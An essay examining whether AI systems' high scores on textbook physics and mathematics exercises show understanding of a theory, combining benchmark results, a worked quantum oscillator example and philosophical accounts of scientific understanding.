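# Does solving textbook exercises show that an AI system understands a theory?

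## Textbook exercises, AI scores and the question of understanding

AI systems now solve most of the exercises in undergraduate physics and mathematics textbooks, and many of those in graduate ones. Teachers have long taken this ability as a sign that a student understands the subject. It is an open question whether it is also a sign of understanding in an AI system, which may instead have become very good at producing solutions of familiar kinds.

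A theory in physics, such as Newtonian mechanics, is a set of concepts and laws used to work out how some part of the world behaves. In mathematics, a theory is a set of definitions and axioms together with the theorems that follow from them, as in group theory. Here, "framework" means a whole theory: its concepts, laws, methods, limits of validity and the relations among them. Someone who can use Newton's laws but doesn't know that they fail near the speed of light knows only part of the framework.

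A textbook exercise is a problem with a known answer that can be solved with the methods of its chapter. So a student who has just read the chapter on conservation of energy knows roughly how to solve the problem before reading it. Bralin and Rebello (2025), in *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics*, repeat an old complaint of physics educators that students look for a nearby formula or worked example and then "plug-and-chug".

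### How developers train language models and testers score them

The systems at issue are large language models. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, including lecture notes, textbooks and homework forums, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the values to raise the probability of the token that came next. Later, people write or rate answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they wrote or preferred.

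Most leading models are now reasoning models, which developers have trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. A common training method is to set problems with checkable answers and reward the attempts that end correctly. This method rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer as much as good reasoning.

Testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a marking scheme. Because a model's output varies from run to run, they usually ask each question several times and report the average score. The marker may be a person, a program that compares formulas, or a second language model.

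All this is open to contamination, the presence of test questions or near copies of them in the training data. Textbook exercises are about the worst case, because their solutions have circulated online for decades. One defence is to keep test material private. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, doubled the weight of private material in its index to 40% in September 2026. Another is to reword the questions and then compare results on those with and without available solutions. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) did this with 272 proof problems from sources such as graduate textbooks and qualifying exams. An AI search agent found online solutions for 88 of them and none for 126, and the models' pass rates on the two groups differed by about one percentage point. This is mildly reassuring, but a search of the open web cannot reach every book or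 private dataset used in training, so the training data may have included solutions to some of the 126 too.

### One exercise in full

Take a particle of mass m on a spring, swinging with angular frequency ω. In quantum mechanics such a particle, called a harmonic oscillator, can have only certain energies:

Eₙ = ħω(n + ½), with n = 0, 1, 2, …

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and adjacent levels are always ħω apart. Now a constant force F pulls on the particle, as an electric field would if the particle were charged. The force adds a term −Fx to the energy, where x is the particle's position. The exercise is to find the new energy levels.

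This material is standard. In the survey reported in *Characterization of Upper-Level Undergraduate Quantum Mechanics Courses in the U.S* (2025), all 22 instructors of the second course rated the oscillator an important topic, and 91% said the same of perturbation theory, the relevant method. Graduate courses cover the material again.

Perturbation theory starts from a problem one can solve exactly and treats the added term as a small correction, calculated in successive powers of F. The first-order correction is the average of the added term in the undisturbed state. An undisturbed oscillator is as likely to be on the left as on the right, so the average of x is zero, and so is the first-order correction.

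At second order, every other level k contributes the square of a "matrix element", a number measuring how strongly the added term links level k to level n, divided by the energy difference Eₙ − Eₖ. Position links only neighbouring rungs. The squared matrix element of x is ħ(n + 1)/(2mω) for the rung above and ħn/(2mω) for the rung below. The shift is therefore

F² · ħ/(2mω) · [ −(n + 1)/(ħω) + n/(ħω) ] = −F²/(2mω²).

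The n has dropped out, so every level moves down by the same amount. Most solutions stop here.

There is a shorter route, which uses only school algebra. Completing the square in the potential energy gives

½mω²x² − Fx = ½mω²(x − F/(mω²))² − F²/(2mω²).

The right-hand side is the original spring potential, centred on a new point, plus a constant. Moving the origin does not change the kinetic energy, so the levels are exactly ħω(n + ½) − F²/(2mω²). The spacing is still ħω, and all corrections from third order onward are zero. A weight hung on a spring behaves the same way, since gravity lowers the point it oscillates about but does not change the frequency.

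A solver could reach the correct answer, −F²/(2mω²), in three different ways. The least demanding is recall, in which the solver has seen the problem, or one much like it, and reproduces the result. The page for Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a benchmark of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, includes an example. Its sample solution to a problem about a three-dimensional oscillator gives the problem's name, then substitutes n = 3 into two standard formulas.

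Having a method is more than that. A solver who can apply the second-order formula can handle many added terms besides −Fx, including ones no textbook has printed, but may still not know why n cancelled or that the "approximate" answer is exact.

A solver may also see why the answer holds. The spacing of the levels depends on the curvature of the potential, and a linear term has no curvature, so the force only shifts the potential sideways and down. Someone who sees this can also tell when the answer would fail. Suppose the spring is slightly stiffer at large stretches, so that the potential contains a further term λx⁴, with λ small and positive. The curvature now varies with position, so a force that moves the particle to a new centre also changes the frequency there. "Structural grasp" will mean this sensitivity to the relations from which an answer follows, which lets one say what would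 change if a premise changed.

Some follow-up questions would help to tell the three apart:

- Does the answer still hold when the force is very strong? The usual condition for perturbation theory is that the matrix elements of the added term be small compared with the gaps between levels. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025) uses this very condition as its example of what a model needs to know beyond the formula. Here, though, a solver who recites the condition will wrongly conclude that the answer fails. It holds for a force of any strength.
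- Could someone who measures only the frequencies of light that the particle absorbs detect the force? No, because those frequencies depend on the gaps.
- What if the added term is λx³ instead of −Fx? A problem in *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a graduate course, has students show that the first-order shift is again zero for every n. The resemblance ends there. The second-order shift is larger for higher levels, and the potential has no floor on one side, so strictly speaking there is no lowest state at all.
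- With the λx⁴ term present, does the force change the spacing? It does. To first order in λ, the quartic term alone widens the gap above level n by 3λħ²(n + 1)/(m²ω²), and the force widens every gap by a further 6λħF²/(m³ω⁵).
- For which levels is that last result least reliable? The high ones. The quartic correction grows roughly as n² while the original energy grows only as n, and *Perturbative results of fractional quantum mechanics for two particular systems* (2026) notes the same loss of accuracy with rising energy.

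The list is an imperfect test of understanding. A patient solver with a good method can solve the cubic and quartic cases by calculation, without any insight. The question about strong forces is harder to answer that way, because nobody can compute infinitely many corrections one at a time. But once the question and its answer are published, a solver can recall the answer.

### Where the scores stand

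In 2025, Bralin and Rebello tested o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model released that January, on 408 text-only problems from the first volume of Halliday and Resnick's *Fundamentals of Physics*, a standard first-year textbook. They ran each problem five times and counted it as solved only if all five final answers matched the key. The model solved 384, or 94%. Its failures varied. In one problem, a particle on a circle had made three quarters of a turn, but the model's solution accounted for only a quarter turn. In another, the physics was right but the model got a square root badly wrong. Bralin and Rebello note that the training data may contain enough problems of this kind to make high accuracy unsurprising.

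In *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, the same two researchers, Bralin and Rebello (2026), tested a slightly newer model, o4-mini from April 2025, on 1,203 problems from both volumes. Its overall accuracy was 90%, with 96% on text-only problems and 79% on those with a picture. Accuracy fell from 94% on the problems the textbook marks as easy to 84% on the hard ones. These results came out in July 2026, when the model was more than a year old.

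Later models overcame the weakness with pictures. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) tested models in November and December 2025 on university questions in mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro came close to full marks and read the diagrams accurately. The question sets were small, with 18 questions in text and 15 with diagrams. But the marking was unusually informative, because people read the working and gave zero for a correct final value forced out of faulty steps.

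Graduate problems at first looked much harder for AI systems. *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) drew 520 calculation problems from 17 textbooks, mostly on the physics of solids and liquids. The best system tested, Grok 4 from xAI, got 29% right. For most of the other systems, the most common error was misusing a concept or a physical model.

That figure describes the models of 2025, and low scores in general also call for caution because they can result from faults in the benchmarks. In September 2026, a team centred at Yale had physicists examine answers that automatic markers had rejected on six physics benchmarks, which did not include CMPhysBench. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* that many of the apparent errors were faults in the benchmarks. One marking program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the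 key had the equivalent expression √6P/18. Some questions lacked the data needed to answer them. On the three benchmarks built from exercises and exam-style problems, only four of 152 rejected answers were the model's own mistakes. The table gives average scores over four attempts, in per cent, before and after the team repaired the marking and removed faulty questions.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
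|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics (undergraduate) | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| PHYBench (school to Olympiad) | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| PRISM-Physics (advanced) | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 |

The corrected figures probably overstate the models' performance slightly, because the physicists looked for faulty questions only among the answers that the markers had rejected. A faulty question stayed in if the model's answer happened to match the key. This effect is far too small to explain the rise from 13% to 95%.

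Results on mathematical proofs are similar but vary more. Gonzalez and colleagues had experts mark the work of five models from 2025. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed on 86% of the problems and GPT-5 Pro on 77%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on every problem in differential equations, where a proof often follows a standard method, but on only 27% in combinatorics, where the solver frequently has to invent an object. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed on 100% and 73%, respectively.

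Newer models have overtaken every one of these. Many of them can be compared on GPQA Diamond, where by September 2026 Vals AI listed o4-mini at 74.5%, o3-mini at 75.5%, Grok 4 at 88.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.2%. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new releases, and Artificial Analysis has dropped it from its index, both because the top scores leave so little room for improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also have successors. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind them. Developers now advertise results on research-level problems instead, such as the 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

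### What may be inferred from a score

A score of 95% is direct evidence of one thing: on questions like these, the system's final answers are nearly always right. For someone who needs the answers, that may be enough. The step from there to structural grasp needs a further premise, and a little probability theory shows which. By Bayes' rule, a high score multiplies the odds that a system has structural grasp by the ratio

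P(high score, given grasp) / P(high score, without grasp).

If a system could solve nearly every exercise in the book using only recall and a stock of methods, it would be almost as likely to score highly without understanding the theory as with it. The ratio of these two probabilities would then be close to one, and a high score would barely change the odds that the system understands. A low score, if the marking is sound, would be more informative, because a system that understood the theory should do well. The weight of a high score therefore depends on how likely a system is to get one without understanding, which can't be determined from the score alone.

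The remaining mistakes give some hint of it. Ansari and colleagues describe a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight. It is a standard result that the centre of mass of the fragments continues along the original path, and in all four attempts GPT-5.6 Sol applied this result to the places where the fragments landed. But the fragments can land at different times, so their landing places do not describe the system at any one moment, and the result does not apply without a further assumption. The model misjudged when a result holds, which is what the follow-up questions on the oscillator test. However, this is only one example, from a model that answered about 79% of the corrected questions in that set, and good physicists make this kind of mistake too.

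The question has two parts. The first is empirical. If a system answers nearly all the exercises in a textbook correctly, how likely is it to answer correctly when someone changes a premise, removes a condition or asks where the result stops being true? The second is whether reliably answering such questions is understanding a theory or only a symptom of it, which depends on what one takes understanding to be.

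## What it means to understand a theory, and the test each account implies

Philosophers of science used to leave the study of understanding to psychologists. Carl Hempel, whose work on explanation shaped the field in the mid-twentieth century, regarded understanding as a by-product of science, a subjective feeling that an explanation may or may not produce. This feeling is unreliable, since a student can feel they understood a lecture and then fail the problem sheet. In the past twenty years or so, philosophers have tried to define understanding without relying on this feeling, and an examiner could turn each of their accounts into a test. The tests differ enough that a machine could pass one and fail another.

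A person can understand a theory, such as quantum mechanics, or a phenomenon that the theory explains. Most of the accounts explain understanding a theory in terms of understanding phenomena, and the oscillator can again serve as an example. A constant force on it lowers every energy level equally, so the gaps between the levels stay the same.

### Seeing what follows without calculating

In 2005 two Dutch philosophers of science, Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, published an account that researchers have since adapted for machines. De Regt developed it in his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017). It has two criteria, which Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, take over from the book:

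- Scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with the evidence and is internally consistent.
- A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without calculating exactly.

The test depends mostly on the second criterion. A physicist meets it if she notices that the term −Fx has no curvature and concludes, before working out any matrix elements, that the gaps will not change. A student who gets the same result by working through the second-order formula has not met it, at least on this problem. But the criterion is only a sufficient condition. De Regt leaves room for other signs of intelligibility, so failing this one does not by itself show that the theory is unintelligible to the student.

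On this view, whether a theory is intelligible depends on who is using it. De Regt argues from the history of physics that scientists have valued different qualities in theories, and that their skills determine which qualities help them. He also puts intelligibility ahead of truth, because scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are strictly false. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) concludes that the crucial condition is that scientists can use the theory to predict how a system will behave.

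Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, object that de Regt conflates being able to use a theory with finding its picture of the world believable. A person can be an expert astrologer while thinking astrology is fantasy. They are probably right to separate the two, but the objection doesn't undermine the second criterion, because its wording doesn't require the user to believe the theory. An examiner can therefore apply the criterion to a language model without first deciding whether the model believes anything.

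The phrase about exact calculation is harder to test. It restricts how the candidate reaches the answer, and an examiner can enforce that on people by taking away their paper and giving them ten seconds, since nobody can do second-order perturbation theory in their head that fast. An examiner can also forbid a reasoning model to write out any working, but this doesn't show that it answered without calculating, because the network may do arithmetic internally before it produces its first word. It may also have memorized the answer. The examiner would have to inspect the network's internal computation to find out.

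### An examination for people and machines

Barman and colleagues, including de Regt, avoid the difficulty by dropping the restriction. They define understanding by what an agent can do, however it does it. Their main argument is that we already judge people this way. A lecturer finds out whether a student understands thermodynamics by setting an exam, not by examining the student's brain. Some critics argue that language models don't understand because they don't reason as brains do. Barman and colleagues reply that nobody has shown why understanding should need one particular mechanism.

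They propose a Scientific Understanding Benchmark with questions at three levels. What-questions test whether the agent has the relevant information, such as the charge of the electron. Why-questions require an explanation, and they recommend unusual contrasts (why this rather than that?) whose answers are hard to look up. What-if questions are about how things would be different if circumstances changed. For a weight on a spring, they ask what would happen to its period if someone changed the spring's stiffness, and what would happen if the spring broke.

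Experts in each field would write the questions and keep the answers off the internet. The score would be a weighted count of correct answers. For the oscillator, an examiner might ask for the energy levels, then why the force lowers them all by the same amount, then how a small λx⁴ term would change the gaps between them.

Barman and colleagues considered the objection that a benchmark should keep only the what-if questions, since they are the real test. They answered that an agent that failed all of them would then score zero, however well it explained things, and nobody could see how close it had come. That is a good reason to report the three levels separately, but a weaker reason to add them up. If the benchmark has enough recall questions, a weighted total can hide poor performance on the what-if questions, which make up the third level.

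The two spring questions also test different things. The period is 2π√(m/k), where m is the mass and k is the stiffness, so a solver who knows the formula can see that making the spring four times as stiff halves the period. That question is an ordinary exercise phrased as a what-if. When the spring breaks, the formula no longer applies, and the solver has to notice that. Barman and colleagues draw the same distinction between changing a variable inside the model and changing something outside it, and they recommend the second kind of change for testing more general understanding. The broken-spring question is better for telling structural grasp from a good stock of methods.

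The benchmark remains a proposal. In November 2025 de Regt was still exploring a common measure for people and machines, according to *Does AI understand what it produces?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), the notice for a podcast interview with him. However, *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (De Jong and De Haro, 2025) uses what-if questions to grade how well people understand a technology.

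Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), a group of physicists and chemists, proposed a different test based on the same account in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*. They begin by imagining an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every experiment. Scientists would be delighted to have it, but they would still want to know how it made its predictions. The group's real-world example of an oracle is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

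Krenn and colleagues count a machine as having gained understanding if it meets either of two conditions. The first takes de Regt and Dieks's criterion, that the machine can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact computation, and adds that it must be able to use them in a new context. The second is that the machine can transfer its understanding to a human expert. They build a test from these conditions. A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions the two separately. The teacher understands the theory if the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations in a variety of contexts.

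Barman and colleagues find three faults in this test. A teacher who understands the theory may fail because the student is slow. If teacher and student are equally wrong, the referee can't tell them apart and the teacher passes. The result also depends heavily on who the referee is and what the referee asks. They propose giving the student one exam before the lessons and another afterwards, with different questions on the same material, and measuring the transfer by the rise in the student's score.

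This test is easier to run, but a rise in the student's score is weak evidence that the teacher understands the theory, since a good textbook also raises students' scores without understanding physics. Barman and colleagues would therefore examine the teacher as well, and that exam would provide most of the evidence. Transfer would matter most if a machine arrived at a theory that no human had. No examiner would have an answer key, so the best evidence available might be whether people could learn the theory from the machine and then use it themselves.

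### Having the reason under control

The philosopher Alison Hills also treats understanding as an ability, but she ties it to particular reasons. Suppose that p is a fact and q is the reason for it. Someone who understands why p can follow another person's explanation of p and give one herself. If she learns that q, she can conclude that p. She can also do the same in similar cases, where the fact and the reason are slightly different.

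For the oscillator, p is that the gaps stay the same and q is that a linear term has no curvature. An examiner could ask the candidate to explain this in their own words, then ask about a particle that can oscillate in two dimensions and is pulled at an angle, where the gaps stay the same for the same reason.

The terms −Fx and λx³ look alike, and both give a first-order energy shift of zero, but the cubic term has curvature and changes the gaps between energy levels. A candidate that relies on this resemblance, rather than on the reason the linear term leaves the gaps unchanged, will wrongly conclude that the cubic term leaves them unchanged too. The examiner therefore needs cases that look different but work alike, as well as cases that look alike but work differently. An exam with only the first kind would be too easy for a candidate that tends to say the gaps never change.

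Kareem Khalifa, another philosopher of science, argues against ability accounts in general that the abilities add nothing new. In his view, anyone who knows a correct explanation has already used reliable cognitive abilities in coming to know it, and understanding requires no others. Hills, however, holds that understanding can outlast knowledge. Wilkenfeld (2018), in *Understanding as Compression*, retells her example of a student who learns from a good book why Napoleon was a great general. A history teacher, usually reliable, then tells the student that he was not. If she ignores the teacher, she no longer has the justification that knowledge requires, but she can still explain and infer everything she could before. Philosophers disagree about how much the example proves. Applied to exams, it at least suggests that where a candidate got an explanation doesn't determine whether the candidate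 understands it, so finding the explanation in a model's training data would not settle whether the model understands it.

### Grasping a correct explanation

Khalifa's reply looks weak against a case from Strevens, who is otherwise on his side. In *No Understanding without Explanation* (2013), Strevens asks the reader to pretend that Newton's theory of gravity is exactly true. He then imagines someone who knows Newton's laws and has learned from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but has no idea how the derivation goes. This person knows every part of a correct explanation and knows that the parts fit together, but doesn't understand why Kepler's laws hold.

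He lacks a grasp of the explanation, according to Strevens. This leads to what Strevens calls the simple view, that a person understands a phenomenon scientifically if and only if they grasp a correct explanation of it. Young-earth creationists may grasp every detail of their explanation of the Grand Canyon, a great flood that lasted about a year, but they do not understand how the canyon formed because that explanation is wrong.

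Physics students nevertheless learn to understand Newtonian mechanics, which is false, and historians of chemistry understand the abandoned theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Strevens has a second notion for these cases, "understanding with". On this account, understanding a theory means being able to use it to explain a range of phenomena, with explanations that would be correct if the theory were true. The larger the share of the phenomena explicable with the theory that someone can explain, the better they understand it.

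On this account, testing understanding is close to a sampling problem. The examiner lists what the theory can explain, draws cases at random and counts how many the candidate explains. A textbook's exercises are such a sample, but a badly biased one, because the author chose them to suit each chapter's methods. Most also require a result rather than an explanation.

Strevens's treatment of idealisation suggests a further exam question. Textbooks constantly make false assumptions, such as no friction, no forces between distant gas molecules, or a perfectly linear spring. On his reading, such an assumption is a claim that the neglected factor makes no difference to what is being explained. An examiner can therefore ask why the factor can be ignored in this exercise, and when it could not be. For example, a solver can usually ignore the slight stiffening of a real spring when calculating the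 oscillator's lowest energy levels, but not its high ones. A solver can get full marks on the original exercise without ever noticing the assumption.

Strevens leaves open whether understanding a theory requires constructing explanations or only following them. For understanding phenomena, he thinks construction is too much to ask, since many people who understand the tides could never have worked them out from gravitational physics. He grants that the ability to construct an explanation is strong evidence of understanding. An examiner might therefore want two tests, one in which the candidate produces explanations and one in which it finds the fault in someone else's.

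Strevens acknowledges a large gap in his account, which is that he does not say what grasping is. He calls it the basic relation between the mind and the world, thinks its nature may be the deepest question in philosophy, and does not try to answer it. He does say that a person can grasp an explanation without being able to put it into words. He accepts an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which someone who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may come to understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards and yet be unable to tell anyone. That sounds right for people, but it means that verbal explanation is not necessary for understanding, and the man who took Kepler's laws on trust shows that having the right words is not sufficient either. Language models are extremely good with words, so an examiner who follows Strevens would have to discount their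 fluency by an unknown amount.

Khalifa's own account relies less on grasping when it defines the lowest degree of understanding. As Hubert and Malfatti describe it, someone has minimal understanding of a fact if they have an approximately true belief that some explanation explains it. A student who has read and believed one correct sentence meets this very low standard, and so would almost any current language model, if what it writes expresses beliefs.

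Other things being equal, one person understands a fact better than another by grasping more of its explanations and of the relations among them, which Khalifa calls the explanatory nexus. A person can also understand better by grasping these explanations in a way closer to scientific knowledge, which involves comparing them with rivals. Anyone can dismiss the theory that alien laser guns killed Newton, to use Khalifa's example, but other rivals take work to dismiss. At the top of the scale is ideal understanding, which nobody could improve on.

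Hubert and Malfatti illustrate the importance of connections with a case from the philosopher Christoph Kelp. One can explain how a cannonball falls using Newton's law of gravitation or the conservation of energy. Someone can know both explanations without realising that the second follows from the first. Similarly, one can calculate the oscillator's energy by perturbation theory or by completing the square, and the two methods agree because the exact energy contains no power of F above the second. An examiner who shared Khalifa's view would ask for both derivations and then for the reason they agree, which few textbooks set as an exercise.

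Hubert and Malfatti complain that Khalifa does not say how the nexus should fit with the rest of what a person believes, and de Regt has criticised him for neglecting practical skill. Khalifa would presumably answer de Regt as he answers Hills, by saying that the skill either comes with the knowledge or isn't part of understanding.

### Compression, with numbers

Daniel Wilkenfeld tells a story about a fellow graduate student who saved time preparing for a logic exam by memorising an entire proof. The proof showed that a certain logical system is sound, meaning that it never leads from truths to a falsehood. The student could write it out perfectly, but if he had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician probably wouldn't have the proof memorised. She would remember the main idea, the rules of the system and how such proofs usually go, and work out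 the rest.

On Wilkenfeld's account of what understanding consists in, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and more compact representation. The test this implies is to delete part of what the candidate has learned and see whether the candidate can restore it.

Information theory makes "compact" precise. Suppose a textbook has 1,000 exercises, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 1,023. Ten binary digits, or bits, can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so each answer takes ten bits to store. A solver who memorises each answer separately needs 10,000 bits. This total is L(D), the length of the raw data.

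A second solver has a law that takes 200 bits to write down and gives the right answer to 980 of the questions. She has to store the other 20 answers separately, at ten bits to say which question and ten for its answer, plus ten bits to record how many exceptions there are. That makes 410 bits. The length of her model, L(M), is 200, and the length of what remains to be stored once she has the model, L(D|M), is 410. The model compresses the data if

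L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D),

and here 610 is far below 10,000.

Instead of a law, a third solver has 20 recipes, one for each type of exercise in the book, which together give all the answers. Each recipe takes 200 bits, so he needs 4,000 bits. He has also compressed the data, though less than a solver who has the law.

All three solvers score 100% on the exercises in the book. Suppose an examiner then sets 1,000 new questions, half of them of types that none of the recipes covers. If the law holds as often as before, the second solver gets about 980 right, the third about 500, and the first almost none, apart from lucky guesses. We could have guessed at these differences from the lengths, but not from the scores on the old exercises.

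An obvious objection to Wilkenfeld's account is that a short encoding need not have anything to do with understanding. Someone could notice that a symbol happens to repeat in a proof, store a rule for the repetition and memorise everything else. Wilkenfeld replies that his account is about people, who hardly ever find such tricks useful, though he says that memorising patterns of symbols is a fine way for a computer to store a proof. His reply doesn't answer the objection for machines, which might compress in just the way he sets aside. He also concedes that if a curve-fitter wants to understand only 22 data points, a complicated curve through all of them may give more understanding than a simple curve with a list of errors. The simple curve is better when new data matter, because it predicts the next point.

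Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, revise the account to meet the objection. They begin with why people have a concept of understanding. We need to know whom to trust and learn from, so we look for robust competence, the kind that survives unfamiliar conditions. But robust competence is hard to observe, because we usually see only a few past successes in routine cases. Asking someone to explain a principle or deal with an awkward hypothetical is quicker and more revealing, because it tests for something in the mind that makes the competence robust. On their hypothesis, understanding is our proxy for robust competence. This is also their answer to philosophers such as Robert Brandom, who hold that understanding just is practical mastery, since two people with the same record of success can still differ in what they would do next.

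A mental model is an internal representation that preserves the relations within its subject well enough to support prediction. Prediction makes compression possible, because nobody needs to store what they can predict. If a solver gives probability P to the correct answer, recording that answer takes −log₂ P bits. An answer given a probability of one half takes one bit, while one of 1,024 equally likely answers takes ten. Training a language model to predict the next token lowers the average number of bits needed per token, so language models are at least compressors of text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that this eventually forces them to understand, because a model needs some grasp of the plot to predict the culprit's name at the end of a detective story.

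Queloz and Beckmann do not go that far. They call compression the "shadow" of understanding, and something other than understanding can produce similar compression. Johannes Kepler compressed Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions into three laws. A stenographer could also shorten the tables by inventing a shorthand for recurring terms, but only Kepler's laws would help predict where Venus will be next month. A .zip program works like the shorthand. It finds repeated strings and frequent symbols, which are real patterns, but in the notation rather than in what it describes. So it is useful to ask which structure a compressor has picked up.

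Physics textbooks contain both sorts of structure. Energy is conserved in a frictionless system, and problems in the chapter on energy conservation can usually be solved using energy conservation. A solver that had learned only the second regularity would do well on that chapter, but badly if problems from different chapters were mixed together.

The shortest model is also not always the best. Every connective of elementary logic can be defined using just one, the Sheffer stroke (↑), which means "not both". Using only this connective lowers L(M) but raises L(D|M), because statements become longer. "A or B", for example, becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and everyday reasoning becomes almost unreadable. Wilkenfeld's fellow student had memorised his proof for a system of this kind.

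Queloz and Beckmann's account implies a test with five parts: explaining by principles, predicting new data, solving hard cases, handling counterfactuals, and making errors that form a pattern. The last part is unusual because it treats some errors as evidence of understanding. Someone who applies Newtonian mechanics to fast particles makes errors that grow as the speed approaches that of light, and these errors show where the assumptions stop holding, whereas a solver without a model fails erratically. By this standard, the mistake that Ansari and colleagues found GPT-5.6 Sol making about the exploding projectile counts slightly in its favour, because it was the same in all four attempts. But a solver that recalls one familiar solution and misapplies it every time will also make consistent errors, so the examiner would need to see how the errors change from problem to problem.

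Queloz and Beckmann say that these signs are reliable because it is hard, "at least for human agents", to show them all consistently without a mental model. The qualification is important. Human memory is small, and people have to display and teach what they know, which pushes them towards short principles. In their formula, a learner seeks the model M that minimises

L(D_future|M) + λL(M),

where λ is the weight given to simplicity. Training that rewards accuracy alone puts much less pressure on the second term. They expect it to produce what they call opaque understanding, with excellent predictions from a model too complicated for anyone to communicate. Krenn and colleagues are more hopeful and think that a machine which truly understands something should always be able to explain it, even far beyond the present knowledge of experts. No one has shown that this must be so.

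### One machine, several grades

These philosophers all agree that someone who understands can deal with new cases and say what would happen if things were different, so none of them would accept a high score on familiar exercises as enough. Barman and colleagues state this explicitly in their third level, as does Hills in her similar cases. Strevens's range of phenomena also requires it, as does Wilkenfeld's demand that a small representation generate a lot. Even Khalifa, who is the least interested in special abilities, requires an explanation to cite something that makes a difference to the fact explained.

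The accounts would still conflict over particular machines. Imagine one that answers every textbook exercise on oscillators and nearly every what-if question that examiners have thought of. It needs several pages of algebra for each answer, and it is often wrong when it has to answer at once. Its explanations are correct, and students learn from them. Researchers who examine its internals find no general model of an oscillator, only thousands of separate procedures and a good index for choosing among them.

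Barman and colleagues would have to give this machine nearly full marks, because on their view the examiner should disregard the procedures it uses. It passes Krenn and colleagues' test if its students do well, and it has the abilities on Hills's list. Strevens would say that it understands the theory to a high degree, if "understanding with" means being able to construct explanations. He could not say whether it understands why the gaps stay the same until someone explained what grasping is. The machine does not meet de Regt and Dieks's second criterion, since it sees nothing without calculating, though it might still qualify in some other way.

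Wilkenfeld would give a low grade to a machine that solves exercises with many separate procedures, because a physicist does the same work with a few principles, though he might not be willing to grade a machine at all. In practice he would have trouble calculating the grade. A language model stores its knowledge of oscillators in the same parameters as its knowledge of French and tax law, and nobody knows what share of them to count toward physics. Queloz and Beckmann would also give the machine a low grade, because it lacks a model of the subject. They would predict that it will eventually meet a case its procedures do not cover, and that its failures there will follow no pattern.

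That prediction matters more than the grades. If it is right, examiners who judge by behaviour and those who want to look inside the machine will eventually agree, because enough new questions will reveal that the machine is a patchwork. If a patchwork could keep answering new questions indefinitely, they would still disagree, about a difference that no exam could detect. John Searle and Ned Block built their best-known thought experiments around such machines.

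## Whether any performance can settle the matter

Some philosophers think that anyone who can do everything an expert in a theory can do has mastered it, and that there is nothing further to find out. Others think that a machine could do all of this and understand nothing. If the second group is right, even a perfect score on a perfect exam would not settle whether an AI system understands the theory.

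### Learning a theory from its solved problems

The first view gets much of its support from the way people learn physics. In the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn says he thinks beginners learn much of what a theory says about nature by doing the exercises. He rejects the common picture in which students learn the theory first and then do exercises to get quicker at applying it.

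Kuhn's main example is Newton's second law, f = ma. Students can recite it in a minute, but they almost never calculate with it in that form. For a falling body it becomes mg = m d²s/dt², where s is the distance fallen. For a pendulum of length l at angle θ it becomes mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt², and for two masses joined by springs it becomes a pair of equations, each containing the positions of both masses. Kuhn calls f = ma a "law-sketch" for this reason. A student has to learn to write the right version for situations they haven't seen in a book, and they can't work out how to do so from the law alone.

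Kuhn finds a clue to how students learn in their familiar complaint that they read a chapter, understood it perfectly and then couldn't do the problems at the end. The difficulty usually goes away when they see that a problem is like one they have already solved. Kuhn calls these solved problems exemplars, and he thinks the ability to see such likenesses is the main thing students get from doing exercises.

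Scientists work in the same way, according to Kuhn, and his best example spans about a century. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains enough speed to climb to its original height on another, and he saw this as like the swing of a point pendulum, whose weight is all at a single point. Christiaan Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as many point pendulums tied together. If the ties broke in mid-swing, each point would rise separately, but their common centre of gravity would rise only to its starting height. Daniel Bernoulli saw water running out of a tank as another such pendulum. When a little water leaves through a hole at depth h, the effect is the same as if that water had dropped from the surface to the hole. Water leaving at speed v could rise to a height of v²/(2g), and setting this equal to the fall h gives v = √(2gh).

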